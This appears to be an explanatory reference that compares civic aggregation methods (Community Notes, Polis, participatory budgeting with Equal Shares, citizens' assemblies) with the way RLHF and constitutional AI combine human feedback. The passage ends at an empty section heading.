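# Which lessons from civic voting and deliberation systems apply to aggregating human feedback for AI

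## Civic voting systems and the training of AI on human feedback

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on people's judgments of how the models behave. Those people disagree, so during training the companies have to combine their judgments into one training signal or one set of written principles, a step called feedback aggregation. Cities, governments and online platforms face a similar problem when they consult the public, and some of them have used formal rules for combining opinions in real decisions or public displays. Their track record makes these civic systems an obvious place to look for guidance.

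The main candidates for use in aggregating human feedback for AI are four civic practices: bridging-based ranking, proportional representation, publishing the counting rules, and selecting participants fairly. Bridging-based ranking orders items by their approval across groups that usually disagree, instead of by total approval. Proportional representation gives a group with common preferences influence in proportion to its size.

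### Four civic systems

Community Notes is the crowd-sourced fact-checking system of the social platform X. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts, and they rate one another's notes. A note becomes public only if enough contributors "from different points of view", in X's words, rate it as helpful. The system opened to the public in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes it as the largest deployment of crowdsourced fact-checking to date. X publishes the scoring code and data, and says its own staff cannot edit notes. Meta has adopted the idea for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, where it claims 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, doubts that those numbers show success, and adds that only about one in ten notes on X is published.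 According to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, eight AI bots now write 50% of X's notes. Contributors who rate these notes are judging machine-written text, as people do when they give feedback on an AI model.

Polis is an open-source tool for consulting a crowd. An organiser opens a conversation with a few statements. Participants see one statement at a time, answer agree, disagree or pass, and may add statements of up to 140 characters. The software sorts participants into between two and five opinion groups and shows where the groups agree. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) assembled data from 271 Polis conversations with 8.6 million votes. The best-known user of Polis is vTaiwan, a consultation process that grew out of Taiwan's 2014 protests and has involved more than 200,000 people, according to The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit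 behind Polis. Conversations vary widely in size. The German political movement Aufstehen drew 33,547 participants in 2018, whereas a vTaiwan consultation on AI regulation in 2024 drew 104 online voters and 44 workshop participants, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025).

In participatory budgeting, a city sets aside part of its budget and lets residents decide how to spend it. Porto Alegre in Brazil began the practice in 1989, and cities on several continents have adopted it. Formats differ, but commonly residents propose projects, officials check each proposal for cost and feasibility, and residents then vote on a list of all the remaining projects and their prices. Many cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, but a few have switched to proportional rules.

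A citizens' assembly is a panel of ordinary residents chosen by lottery, a method called sortition. Organisers usually set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and region so that the panel resembles the population. Members hear experts, deliberate over several days or weekends, and write recommendations. Austria's 2022 climate assembly, the Klimarat, had 84 members and met over six weekends. More than 5,000 other people took part in five Polis conversations that ran alongside it. The assembly's recommendations went to Parliament that July.

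### How training on human feedback works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research connecting voting theory to AI training, describes it roughly as follows.

The developer starts with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, gives it a prompt, and samples two or more responses. A person, the annotator, reads two of them and marks the better one. After many such comparisons the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every response a numerical score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which for two responses A and B reads:

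P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Each recorded comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))), and training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty.

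In the last stage the developer trains the language model itself to produce responses that score highly. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus a charge for drifting away from the starting model:

average reward − (1/β) × divergence from the starting model

The divergence measures how much the response probabilities have changed. A larger β weakens the penalty on this change, so training puts more emphasis on increasing reward.

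Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B, and 70 prefer A. If the two scores can take any value, the best fit puts A ahead by ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points. Suppose also that the starting model gives only these two answers, each half the time. With β set to 1, the finished model gives A 70% of the time, which happens to match the annotators. With β set to 5, it gives A 98.6% of the time, and the answer that 30 annotators preferred appears only 1.4% of the time. β is an engineering setting, and the annotators expressed no view on it.

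The reward model combines all annotators' judgments into one score per response, without an explicit rule for doing so. Response A would have the same lead of 0.85 if 70 people firmly preferred A and 30 firmly preferred B, or if all 100 mildly preferred A and each had a 30% chance of marking the wrong box. The first case is a conflict of values and the second is measurement error, but the formula treats both as error. Under idealised conditions, the fitted scores implicitly follow the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that awards points by position in each voter's ranking, and rank the responses in the same order. Some developers take a majority vote among annotators before fitting a model, so a 70–30 split enters the data as if it were unanimous. Others use Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model,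 but still pools everyone's labels.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) calls this way of combining human feedback a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". It is hard to dispute that the method is intransparent, but whether its hidden rule is also flawed depends on what one wants from an aggregation rule.

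### Written principles as a second route

A developer can also write down how the model should behave and train it on the text. Anthropic calls this document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec. Conitzer and colleagues describe two parts of constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. In the first, a language model answers a prompt, receives a principle from the constitution, and revises its answer to fit. This repeats with further principles, and the final answer becomes a training example. In the second, another model receives a prompt, a set of principles and two candidate responses labelled A and B. The probability it assigns to each label becomes training data for a reward model, and the process then continues as in RLHF.

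So the AI makes the comparisons, and people's judgments are combined earlier, when someone writes the constitution. Bai and colleagues wrote that they chose theirs "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. Anthropic later used Polis to draft a constitution with about a thousand US adults, which is the most direct use of a civic tool in AI training so far.

Even if everyone endorsed the same document, its principles would still have to be combined. Principles conflict in particular cases, and as Halpern and colleagues observe, someone or something must still use discretion to resolve the conflict. Selecting principles at random also weights them. If every principle has the same chance of selection, one that appears three times in different words is selected three times as often.

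### The proposal to borrow from social choice theory

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many individuals' preferences into a collective decision. In a paper written after a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, Conitzer and colleagues argue that the theory should guide the choice of who gives feedback, what form it takes, and how developers combine it.

One of their examples shows why the choice of rule matters. Twenty-three voters rank three options. Four rank them A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda count elects C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which compares the options two at a time and discards the narrowest majority when the majorities form a cycle, elects B. The ballots are the same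 in each case, so the choice of rule determines the winner. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, concludes that choosing a method is itself a value judgment. It also presents Community Notes as a case study, so the idea of applying lessons from civic systems is already being taught.

As a remedy, Conitzer and colleagues suggest adding a named rule for combining judgments to the pipeline. In one version, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt instead of a single annotator. A voting rule merges the rankings, and the developer trains the reward model only on the merged ranking. In another version, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, runs it on a set of characteristics that mirrors the affected population, and combines the predicted ratings by an explicit formula. The jury version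 requires several judgments instead of one. The prediction version avoids that extra labour, but its simulated votes will misrepresent any group whose ratings the model predicts badly.

Conitzer and colleagues expect fairer systems, more accurate feedback on factual questions and wider public acceptance. They give reasons for these hopes in a position paper but report no experiments. They don't claim that all of voting theory applies. For example, they point out that protection against people voting under several names matters in an internet poll but not at a faculty meeting where everyone can see the raised hands. They leave open whether the democratic norm that every vote counts equally should apply to AI feedback.

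### What makes AI feedback different

Halpern and colleagues name two features that separate AI training from the usual problems of voting theory. The first is generalisation. A language model can produce an effectively unlimited number of responses, and annotators see very few of them. The reward model must extend their judgments to responses nobody compared, prompts nobody tried, and a population most of whom gave no feedback. Participatory budgeting does not raise this problem in the same way, because the ballot lists the projects the city may build and the votes settle only that year's spending. Members of an assembly do stand in for people outside the room, but they directly answer the question that the public authority put to them.

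The second feature is that the reward model is an intermediate product, whereas a count of votes normally settles the outcome. The final model's behaviour is what counts, and Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not lead to a final model that shares them. In the example with β, the same reward scores produced a 70–30 split or a near-monopoly depending on a later setting. Evidence that a voting rule improves a reward model is therefore weaker than evidence that it improves what users see.

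### A test for transfer

Much civic practice relies on two conditions that are usually missing from AI feedback. One is bounded choice, in which voters decide among a fixed list of options they can see and compare. Participatory budgeting is the clearest example. Polis and Community Notes meet this condition only in part because participants keep adding items, although each vote is still on a text the voter can see. In RLHF, the annotator compares two visible responses, but the resulting decision covers everything the model might say. Even the set of options is unclear. Conitzer and colleagues consider all possible settings of the network's parameters, which they rule out as conceptually intractable, then all possible responses to a prompt, then probability distributions over responses.

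The other condition is democratic authority, which entitles a decision to bind people because of who made it and how, not because it is correct. A city vote on a budget can have this authority by delegation from an elected council. Community Notes works at scale without it, since X is a private company, but a note under a post binds nobody. AI developers have mostly recruited annotators through crowd-work platforms and contractors, which gives those annotators no mandate from anyone. Feedback is also only one of many points at which people make decisions about an AI system. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) list others in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, including whether to build a system for a given use at all, which data to collect and what objective to train for. A few people typically make these choices centrally, with wider preferences combined implicitly or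 not at all, and even a perfect count of annotators' votes would not change that.

The test for each practice below is to list the conditions under which it worked in civic use and check whether each condition holds for AI feedback. This test was devised for this reference, and none of the works cited proposes it in this form. If all the conditions hold, the practice carries over. If one is missing but something else can serve the same purpose, the practice carries over in changed form. If one is missing and nothing can replace it, the practice does not carry over. The test's weak point is that the list of conditions may be incomplete, because a civic system may have worked for reasons that nobody wrote down.

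## Observed results of Community Notes and Polis

Community Notes and Polis compute bridging-based rankings differently. Community Notes places every contributor on a line and scores notes by the approval that these positions do not explain. Polis sorts participants into groups and multiplies the groups' rates of agreement.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Contributors rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then fits one model to all the ratings. The predicted rating of note n by rater u is:

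predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the overall mean, a baseline shared by every rating. The rater intercept i(u) captures how generous a person is with helpful ratings. The rater factor f(u) and the note factor f(n) are positions on a number line, so their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The model estimates these positions from the ratings alone, placing people who judge the same notes alike close together. The note intercept i(n) is the approval left over after the model accounts for generosity and viewpoint, and X treats it as the note's helpfulness score.

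The results depend on the fitting procedure as well as the formula. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the quantity that the software minimises, which is the sum of the squared prediction errors, 0.15 times the square of each intercept, and 0.03 times the square of each factor. The last two terms are penalties, known as regularisation, that keep each parameter close to zero unless a larger value fits the ratings sufficiently better. Because the penalty is five times as large for intercepts (helpfulness) as for factors (viewpoint), the fit assigns most of the approval to viewpoint when either could explain a set of ratings.

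A small calculation, made for illustration, shows the effect. Suppose that raters sit at +1 or −1 on the line, that all are equally generous, and that the baseline is 0.4. A helpful rating is then 0.6 above the baseline and an unhelpful one 0.4 below it. With the raters' positions held fixed, ten ratings give a note these values:

| Ratings received | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|
| Five helpful from each side | 0.59 | 0 |
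| Ten helpful, all from the +1 side | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Five helpful from +1, five unhelpful from −1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

In this example, a note that ten people on one side rated helpful and nobody rated unhelpful scores no better than a note that split the two sides. Even a thousand helpful ratings from the +1 side would leave its intercept at 0.10. A higher score requires helpful ratings from the other side, and having no ratings from that side has the same effect here as having unhelpful ones.

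Regularisation also keeps the intercepts of notes with few ratings closer to zero. *Two Fault Lines* explains that the penalty on each note is fixed, while the weight of the evidence grows with every rating. With the penalties above, one helpful rating from a neutral rater would produce an intercept of 0.52 instead of 0.60, and five such ratings would produce 0.58. This effect is too weak to keep out poorly tested notes by itself, so X also requires a note to have at least five ratings before it can receive a status, and a rater to have made at least ten ratings before their ratings count.

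The main threshold for display is a note intercept of 0.40, but it no longer fully determines which notes X displays. *Two Fault Lines*, which refitted the base model on data from June 2026, lists further requirements in the deployed system. The note factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes notes with a strong slant, and helpful ratings must outnumber unhelpful ones by a set margin. Additional models cover particular topics and groups of contributors. The Community Notes documentation page *contributor scores* describes a second round of scoring that includes only raters with a helpfulness score of at least 0.66. X has also tested a "Gaussian Model", intended to surface more notes, on a random group of users, and a Gaussian step is now part of the pipeline that *Two Fault Lines* describes.

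### How Polis scores a statement

Polis starts from a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty because few people vote on everything. The software fills the gaps with each statement's average vote, then reduces the table to two dimensions using principal component analysis, a technique that finds the directions along which participants differ most. A clustering algorithm then groups participants who are close together. It tries each permitted number of groups and keeps the number that separates participants most clearly.

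For each group and statement, Polis estimates a rate of agreement:

estimated agreement = (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Adding 1 to a group's count of agreements and 2 to its count of votes prevents extreme estimates from a handful of votes. A statement with no votes in a group starts at one half, and a single agreement moves it to two thirds rather than to 1. Polis multiplies the estimates across groups to get the group-informed consensus.

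Suppose a conversation has a group of 80 people and a group of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agrees in group of 80 | Agrees in group of 20 | Total agrees | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 75 | 2 | 77 | 76/82 × 3/22 ≈ 0.13 |
| Statement 2 | 52 | 14 | 66 | 53/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.44 |

Statement 1 leads on raw votes, but statement 2's Polis score is more than three times as high. About two thirds of each group accept statement 2, while almost everyone in the small group declines statement 1.

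Group size has almost no effect on the score, apart from the small correction for few votes. A group of twenty can lower a statement's score as much as a group of eighty can. This protects minorities that the software identifies as a group, but the result also depends on how many groups the software finds. If 60% of group A and 95% of group B accept one proposal, while 80% of A and 65% of B accept a rival, the first proposal wins by 0.57 to 0.52. If the software had instead divided group A into two groups with identical opinions, A's rate would enter the product twice, and the rival would win by 0.42 to 0.34 with the same votes.

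Other formulas avoid this problem. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe max-min agreement, which ranks statements by their lowest rate of agreement in any group. Dividing a group into identical halves leaves that minimum unchanged. In the table above, statement 1 would score 10% and statement 2 would score 65%. However, a bad estimate for one group can eliminate a good statement. For that reason, when Konya and colleagues used bridging with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024, they also ran the Community Notes model and kept the statements that passed either test. A language model condensed these into collective statements, each of which won at least 84% agreement on every side. The participants were already committed to peacebuilding, so the case shows that the method can find common ground where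 some exists, but not how often it would succeed among people without that commitment.

### What changed when bridging replaced majority rule

In its first year, Community Notes showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were positive. Twitter (now X) switched to the bridging model on 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before the change with the seven months after it.

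Contributors' estimated positions became less sharply divided into two camps. Bertani and colleagues also built a network of who approved of whose notes and measured how neatly it split into two opposing blocs, on a scale from zero (no more division than chance would produce) to one (a perfect split). The value fell from 0.740 to 0.649. However, the negative share of the network's links rose from 32% to 39%, so people disagreed more often, but their disagreements followed the divide between the two blocs less strictly.

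The timing of the decline in polarisation is consistent with an effect of the new rule, which a banner in the rating interface announced to contributors. But the study has no comparison group that stayed under majority rule, and the number of people submitting ratings roughly doubled between the two periods. The decline also appeared among contributors who were active in both periods, so newcomers are unlikely to explain all of it. Events on the platform or in the news remain possible causes.

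The result on quality is weaker. Ten outside evaluators judged each of 160 notes, half from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). Bertani and colleagues drew the notes at random, whether or not the system had approved them, so the comparison is about the notes people wrote and gives little information on whether bridging selects better notes than a majority vote would. The better evidence on selection is earlier work cited by Chuai and colleagues, in which the algorithm selected accurate notes with broad support.

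### Effects on readers

Twitter reported in 2022, when it opened the notes to all US users, that people who saw a note were 15–35% less likely to like or retweet the post than people who saw the post alone. In its surveys of between 3,000 and more than 19,000 participants, readers from different parties found the notes about equally informative. These figures come from Twitter's internal data about its own product. Independent research summarised by Bertani and colleagues found effects in the same direction: posts with a displayed note receive fewer reposts, and the people who wrote them are more likely to delete them.

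In an experiment cited by Bertani and colleagues, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) found that people trusted community notes more than bare misinformation labels. Notes explain what is wrong with a post, and readers seem to value the explanation. The experiment doesn't show how much of the trust comes from bridging, because people might trust a well-sourced explanation just as much if it were chosen by some other rule.

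Notes have less practical effect because they appear late. Displayed notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, while half of a post's reposts typically occur within about six hours, according to research cited by Bertani and colleagues. If the number of remaining reposts kept halving every six hours, a note arriving after 26 hours could prevent only about 5% of reposts, even if it stopped all further sharing. Some notes appear much faster and can do more good, but a note can have a large effect on the readers who see it and still have a small effect on the total spread of a false claim.

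Part of the delay is deliberate. According to X's documentation from March 2025, every note waits at least 30 minutes so that more ratings can arrive. The wait can extend by up to 180 minutes if a statistical model predicts that the note will later lose its approval.

### How many notes appear, and how many last

X publishes only about one in ten proposed notes, by several counts. In data from late 2022 to July 2024, Chuai and colleagues counted 43,782 displayed notes out of 437,396, or 10.0%. *Two Fault Lines* gives a worldwide rate of 10.85% for its June 2026 data, and Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* reports 10.9%. These rates are close to the often-repeated figure of "fewer than 10%", which Social Media Today attributes to a Bloomberg analysis.

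The overall 10% of proposed notes that are displayed doesn't measure the share of deserving notes displayed, because proposals include poor notes, several notes on one post, and notes arguing that a post needs no correction. About 13% of posts with at least one proposed note end up displaying one. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 posts about the US election that it judged misleading and for which contributors had proposed accurate notes. On 209 of them, or 74%, users in general saw no such note. This figure comes closer than the overall 10% to measuring how often notes are wrongly withheld, but it should not stand for the whole system, because it relies on the group's own judgment of accuracy and covers a subject on which agreement across parties is unusually hard to reach.

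A note can lose its approval because the software keeps updating scores as ratings arrive. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost approval and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about politics or health, or on posts by influential users or left-leaning authors. Displaying a note triggered a surge of ratings. Contributors whose past ratings resembled the note author's became more supportive, while those with opposing records became more negative. Simulations suggested that the negative ratings contributed substantially to the disappearances.

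This may be a backlash that removes sound notes. It may equally be a correction, since a few early raters can agree on a note when a larger group would not. The rating data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not record which of the lost notes were accurate. Either way, in almost a third of cases, the first raters agreed but the wider group did not. A developer who collects a few judgments per response and then freezes them for training would have no later ratings to reveal the same problem.

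### Polis in Taiwan

Polis maps opinion for organisers but does not determine what is displayed or enacted, so its practical results depend on what organisers and the authorities do next. vTaiwan has the longest record of these results in national policy.

vTaiwan's best-known case concerned Uber, whose drivers in Taiwan carried passengers without taxi licences. In the summer of 2015 vTaiwan opened a Polis conversation on how to regulate the service. Participants divided into supporters and opponents, but both groups agreed with some statements. One, with about 95% agreement, urged the government to press taxi companies to match the quality of Uber's service. Officials, Uber and taxi representatives then discussed the results at a public meeting. In 2016 the government pledged to let taxis operate through apps without the traditional yellow paint, as long as they did not undercut metered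 fares. It also promised to require apps to show the car's identity, an estimated fare and customer ratings. New rules that year created a category of taxi along these lines.

The government had adopted proposals that both camps supported, but they did not resolve the conflict between Uber and the taxi trade over who could carry passengers and under what licence. Uber did not move its existing drivers into the new category, and it suspended its service in February 2017 after the authorities raised fines sharply. It came back two months later by working with licensed car-rental firms. In 2019 the transport ministry changed the rules again to push those drivers into the taxi system.

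In a consultation on selling alcohol online, participants agreed on safeguards such as payment by credit card and collection at convenience stores, where staff can check a buyer's age. The government put these ideas into a draft bill in 2016, but the ban on online sales stayed in place.

vTaiwan's organisers counted 26 national issues by 2018 and said that more than 80% had led to government action. Action is a looser standard than adoption, and the alcohol bill would presumably qualify. Nor does the count reveal what ministries would have done without Polis, or how much to credit the software and how much the meetings that followed it. The record supports a modest claim: a bridging score helped to find proposals that a willing government could use. Ministers were free to ignore them, and nothing comparable to a vote obliged parliament to act.

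### Conditions behind these results

Participants in both systems, like annotators of AI responses, each judge only a tiny part of a growing stock of items. The data behind *Two Fault Lines* contain 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million people. That averages about 91 ratings per note and 199 per person but covers only about one in 11,700 possible rater-note pairs, so bridging evidently does not require every participant to rate every item.

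Estimating raters' viewpoints requires the same people to rate repeatedly, and to rate items that others have rated too. A single judgment gives the software almost no information about where a person stands. An AI developer who stores only the preferred and rejected responses, with no record of who chose them, cannot estimate viewpoints. A developer who gives each comparison to only one annotator cannot tell whether a response has broad or one-sided approval. Developers could address these problems by keeping an anonymous identifier for each annotator and showing some responses to many people. They have one advantage over X, whose volunteers choose what to rate, because they can assign items so that the judgments overlap. This requires more judgments per response.

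Community Notes also needs ratings from both sides. *Two Fault Lines* found lower publication rates in small language communities, mainly because their notes attracted fewer ratings. Greek notes had a publication rate of 7.76%, compared with 10.85% worldwide. When the analysis held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, and only Hindi remained below the worldwide figure. A small or one-sided group of annotators would cause a similar problem in AI feedback, because the aggregation model cannot measure agreement with people who gave no ratings.

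A harder condition to meet is that people divide along the same main line from one item to the next. In Community Notes, this line broadly follows politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the system's inferred positions with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that the algorithm captured the main polarising divisions. But *Two Fault Lines* identified a further axis, largely independent of left and right, which it interprets as trust in institutions. Adding this axis to the model improved its predictions of unseen ratings, but adding another helped little.

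The omission affects which notes X publishes. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the institutional axis, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. The low-scoring notes may have been less helpful, and they scored equally low when the model included both axes, so the gap is not simply an error caused by using one axis. However, the one-axis model does not show that people at one end of the institutional axis supported these notes.

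Disagreements about AI responses may have even less common structure. Two annotators could agree about politics but disagree about how cautious medical advice should be or how blunt a reply should sound. If there is no common structure, a single viewpoint score will describe few of these disagreements, and approval "across viewpoints" will mean little. A developer can test this before adopting a bridging rule by checking whether positions learned on some topics predict judgments on others, as *Two Fault Lines* did. Or the developer can define the groups in advance from what participants say about themselves, as Konya and colleagues did with Israelis and Palestinians. The developer then doesn't need to infer groups from repeated ratings, but someone must decide which social divisions count.

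Incentives also shape the ratings. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), new contributors to Community Notes must earn a rating score of 5 before they can write notes, which they do by giving ratings that match a note's eventual status. This rewards both careful judgment and guessing what others will conclude. Bertani and colleagues suggest that it may also favour unhelpful ratings, since pointing to a flaw takes less effort than verifying a source. The observed results come from the algorithm and this incentive together, so anyone using the algorithm for AI feedback would have to decide whether to adopt the incentive too.

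### True notes that divide raters

Bridging measures approval across viewpoints, not accuracy, so it can pass a false note that appeals to both camps or reject a true one that offends either camp. Critics of Community Notes worry most about true notes being rejected. Social Media Today gives the example of claims that the 2020 US election was rigged, where supporters of the two parties are unlikely to agree on a correction.

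Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested the pattern on 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings. They found that the system systematically undermoderates polarising content, and that notes about recent elections in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany fared worse than other notes. They attribute this to the design, because a rule that selects for agreement between parties will publish less where parties disagree. Their finding does not establish that the missing notes were true. The sample from the Center for Countering Digital Hate is direct evidence about accuracy, but it is small and hand-picked. Taken together, the two sources suggest that bridging probably withholds many accurate notes on divisive subjects, though neither gives a reliable rate.

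From the beginning, the designers of Community Notes preferred missing good notes to displaying bad ones. In the paper that introduced the algorithm, quoted in *Community Notes by X*, they valued precision over recall. In Asterisk's interview *The Making of Community Notes*, they describe looking for something that people across the political spectrum would trust and find helpful. On this view, a system that published notes over one party's objections would soon look partisan to that party and lose its influence on the readers it most needed to reach.

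That is a good defence of a high threshold, but it answers only part of the objection. Precision and recall weight every missed note equally, whereas the missed notes here cluster around elections and other contested subjects, where false claims may do the most damage. Leaving false claims unmarked can also mislead readers. *Two Fault Lines* cites research on an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some false headlines make the unmarked ones look more accurate. Twitter found that readers of all parties valued the notes, but those readers saw only notes that had already passed a test of cross-party appeal. To know whether the withheld notes would have persuaded anyone or damaged trust, X would have to show some of them to a random sample of users and measure the response.

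The designers' defence also relies on X being able to leave a post without a note when contributors disagree, an option that AI developers often lack. A language model asked about a disputed election has to respond in some way, and people can rate even a refusal. If a developer rewarded only answers that both camps approve of, the highest score could go to an accurate answer that both respect or to a vague one that neither objects to, and the bridging score alone would not distinguish them.

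## Observed results of proportional voting on city budgets

While bridging selects items that opposing groups both accept, a proportional rule divides the outcome so that each group gets some items of its own, including ones that other groups dislike. Participatory budgeting has the longest practical record of applying this idea with a computed rule. More than 7,000 jurisdictions have run participatory budgets, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026). Polish law requires one in every major city. According to *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* (MacRae, 2025), more than half of Europe's schemes are in Poland.

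Most schemes fund the projects with the most votes first, a rule known as a greedy count. It is easy to explain, but a large group that votes alike can take the whole budget.

### The Method of Equal Shares

Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron introduced the Method of Equal Shares in 2021 to prevent that outcome. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, a page on the method's website, sets out these steps:

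1. Divide the budget equally among the voters, as virtual money.
2. Remove every project whose supporters cannot pay for it together.
3. Give each remaining project an effective vote count. A supporter who can pay an equal part of the cost counts as one vote, a supporter who can pay only half of that part counts as half a vote, and a supporter with no money left counts as zero.
4. Fund the project with the highest effective count, split its cost as equally as possible among its supporters, and deduct the payments.
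5. Repeat from step 2 until no project is affordable.

Suppose a city has a budget of 100 and ten voters. Six voters approve projects A1, A2 and A3, which cost 30 each, and the other four approve project B, which costs 40. A greedy count, which funds projects in order of votes, spends 90 on A1, A2 and A3. The remaining 10 is not enough for B, so the four voters who approved it get nothing.

Under Equal Shares, every voter starts with 10. A1's six supporters pay 5 each for it and another 5 each for A2. That leaves them with no money, so A3 drops out although six people voted for it. B's four supporters still have 40 between them, which is exactly B's price. The city funds A1, A2 and B.

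If B had cost 41, its supporters could not have afforded it, and 40 would have stayed unspent. To avoid such leftovers, organisers usually run the method with a virtual budget larger than the city's real one, while keeping the winners' total cost within the real budget.

The method also has more than one version, and the one Flanigan and Volić describe first funds the project with the lowest price per supporter. Suppose eight people back a project costing 80 and two back a project costing 10. Under the effective count, the first project wins by eight votes to two. Under the lowest-price version, the second wins because its supporters would pay 5 each instead of 10. So a city that chooses proportionality must still decide whether an expensive project counts as a bigger benefit than a cheap one.

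### What happened in the cities

The method's website has results pages for three of the first cities to use it: *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* and *Świecie 2023*. Odermatt, Good and Najdl (2025) wrote the city of Aarau's final report, published in *Stadtidee*, and Yang and Scheurer (2025) describe a cultural fund in Winterthur in an article in *Komitee Equal Shares*.

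| Place | Vote | Money available | Voters | Projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wieliczka, Poland | April 2023 | PLN 1,000,000 | 6,586 | 30 of 64 |
| Aarau, Switzerland | June 2023 | CHF 50,000 | about 1,700 | 17 of 33 |
| Świecie, Poland | September 2023 | PLN 1,070,000 | 2,553 | 17 of 22 |
| Winterthur, Switzerland | March 2025 | CHF 380,000 | 36 members of a panel | 43 of 121 |

Wieliczka was the first city to use Equal Shares, for a budget reserved for environmental projects. Under Equal Shares, 18% of voters got none of the projects they had chosen, compared with 28% under a greedy count of the same ballots. The average voter got 1.61 chosen projects, compared with 1.47 under the greedy count. Equal Shares replaced four projects that the greedy count would have funded with 11 others. Some of these were in the south of the municipality, which would otherwise have received no projects.

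The team that published this comparison included all three inventors of the method, and it chose which measures to present. The figures are probably sound, because the team also published a technical report that lets others check the count. The comparison assumes that people would have voted the same way under a greedy count.

Half of Wieliczka's voters approved only one project, and most of those who got nothing were in this half. Among voters who approved at least two, 9% got nothing, compared with 15% under the greedy count. Virtual money also goes unspent when voters approve few projects. Each voter's real share was about 151 złoty, but the organisers raised the virtual share to 313, and the winners still cost slightly less than a million złoty in total. Świecie responded to this experience by requiring voters to choose at least three projects. It also set a minimum level of support that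 rose with a project's cost. This rule excluded one project that 14.7% of voters supported and that would have taken 48.2% of the budget.

An environmental lesson scheme that lost in Wieliczka shows how a voter can gain by hiding support for another project. The scheme cost 50,000 złoty, and its supporters had 49,998 left after paying for winning projects. About half of them had also voted for a popular park renovation and paid 38,700 złoty towards it. If one of those people had left the renovation off the ballot, other voters would have paid for the renovation and the lesson scheme might have won. Flanigan and Volić list this incentive among the method's open problems.

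In Aarau, each voter distributed ten points among at least three projects. Equal Shares funded ten more projects than a greedy count would have, and the winners came from every district. The greedy count would have funded only city-wide projects and projects in the central district. Turnout was well below the city's target of 5,000, and about a fifth of the voters lived outside the city.

Odermatt and colleagues report that by the end of 2024, residents and the city of Aarau had carried out nine of the 17 projects that won the vote. Five had received extensions, and three had failed for reasons such as cost or the lack of a suitable site. The city had spent CHF 29,262 on the projects and about twice as much on outside support, publicity and events, partly because it was running the process for the first time.

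Winterthur adapted the method for a panel of residents whom a foundation had chosen by lottery. Half of the virtual money was assigned to the members as individuals and half to eight "impact fields", such as community and connection or support for newcomers. Small groups of members awarded points on behalf of each field. The members had chosen the fields, their weights and the even split. The adapted method funded 43 projects. A greedy count would have funded 35 using only the individual votes, or 33 using only the group points. Neither alternative used both kinds of vote, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the counting rule from the effect of the extra information.

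In Winterthur, a project's cost had no detectable effect on whether members gave it points, so accounting for cost was left to the algorithm. Members also gave fewer individual points to projects that had received unexpectedly strong support from the groups. Yang and Scheurer suggest that members were holding back points from likely winners, as voters in Wieliczka also had an incentive to do.

### Recounts of earlier votes

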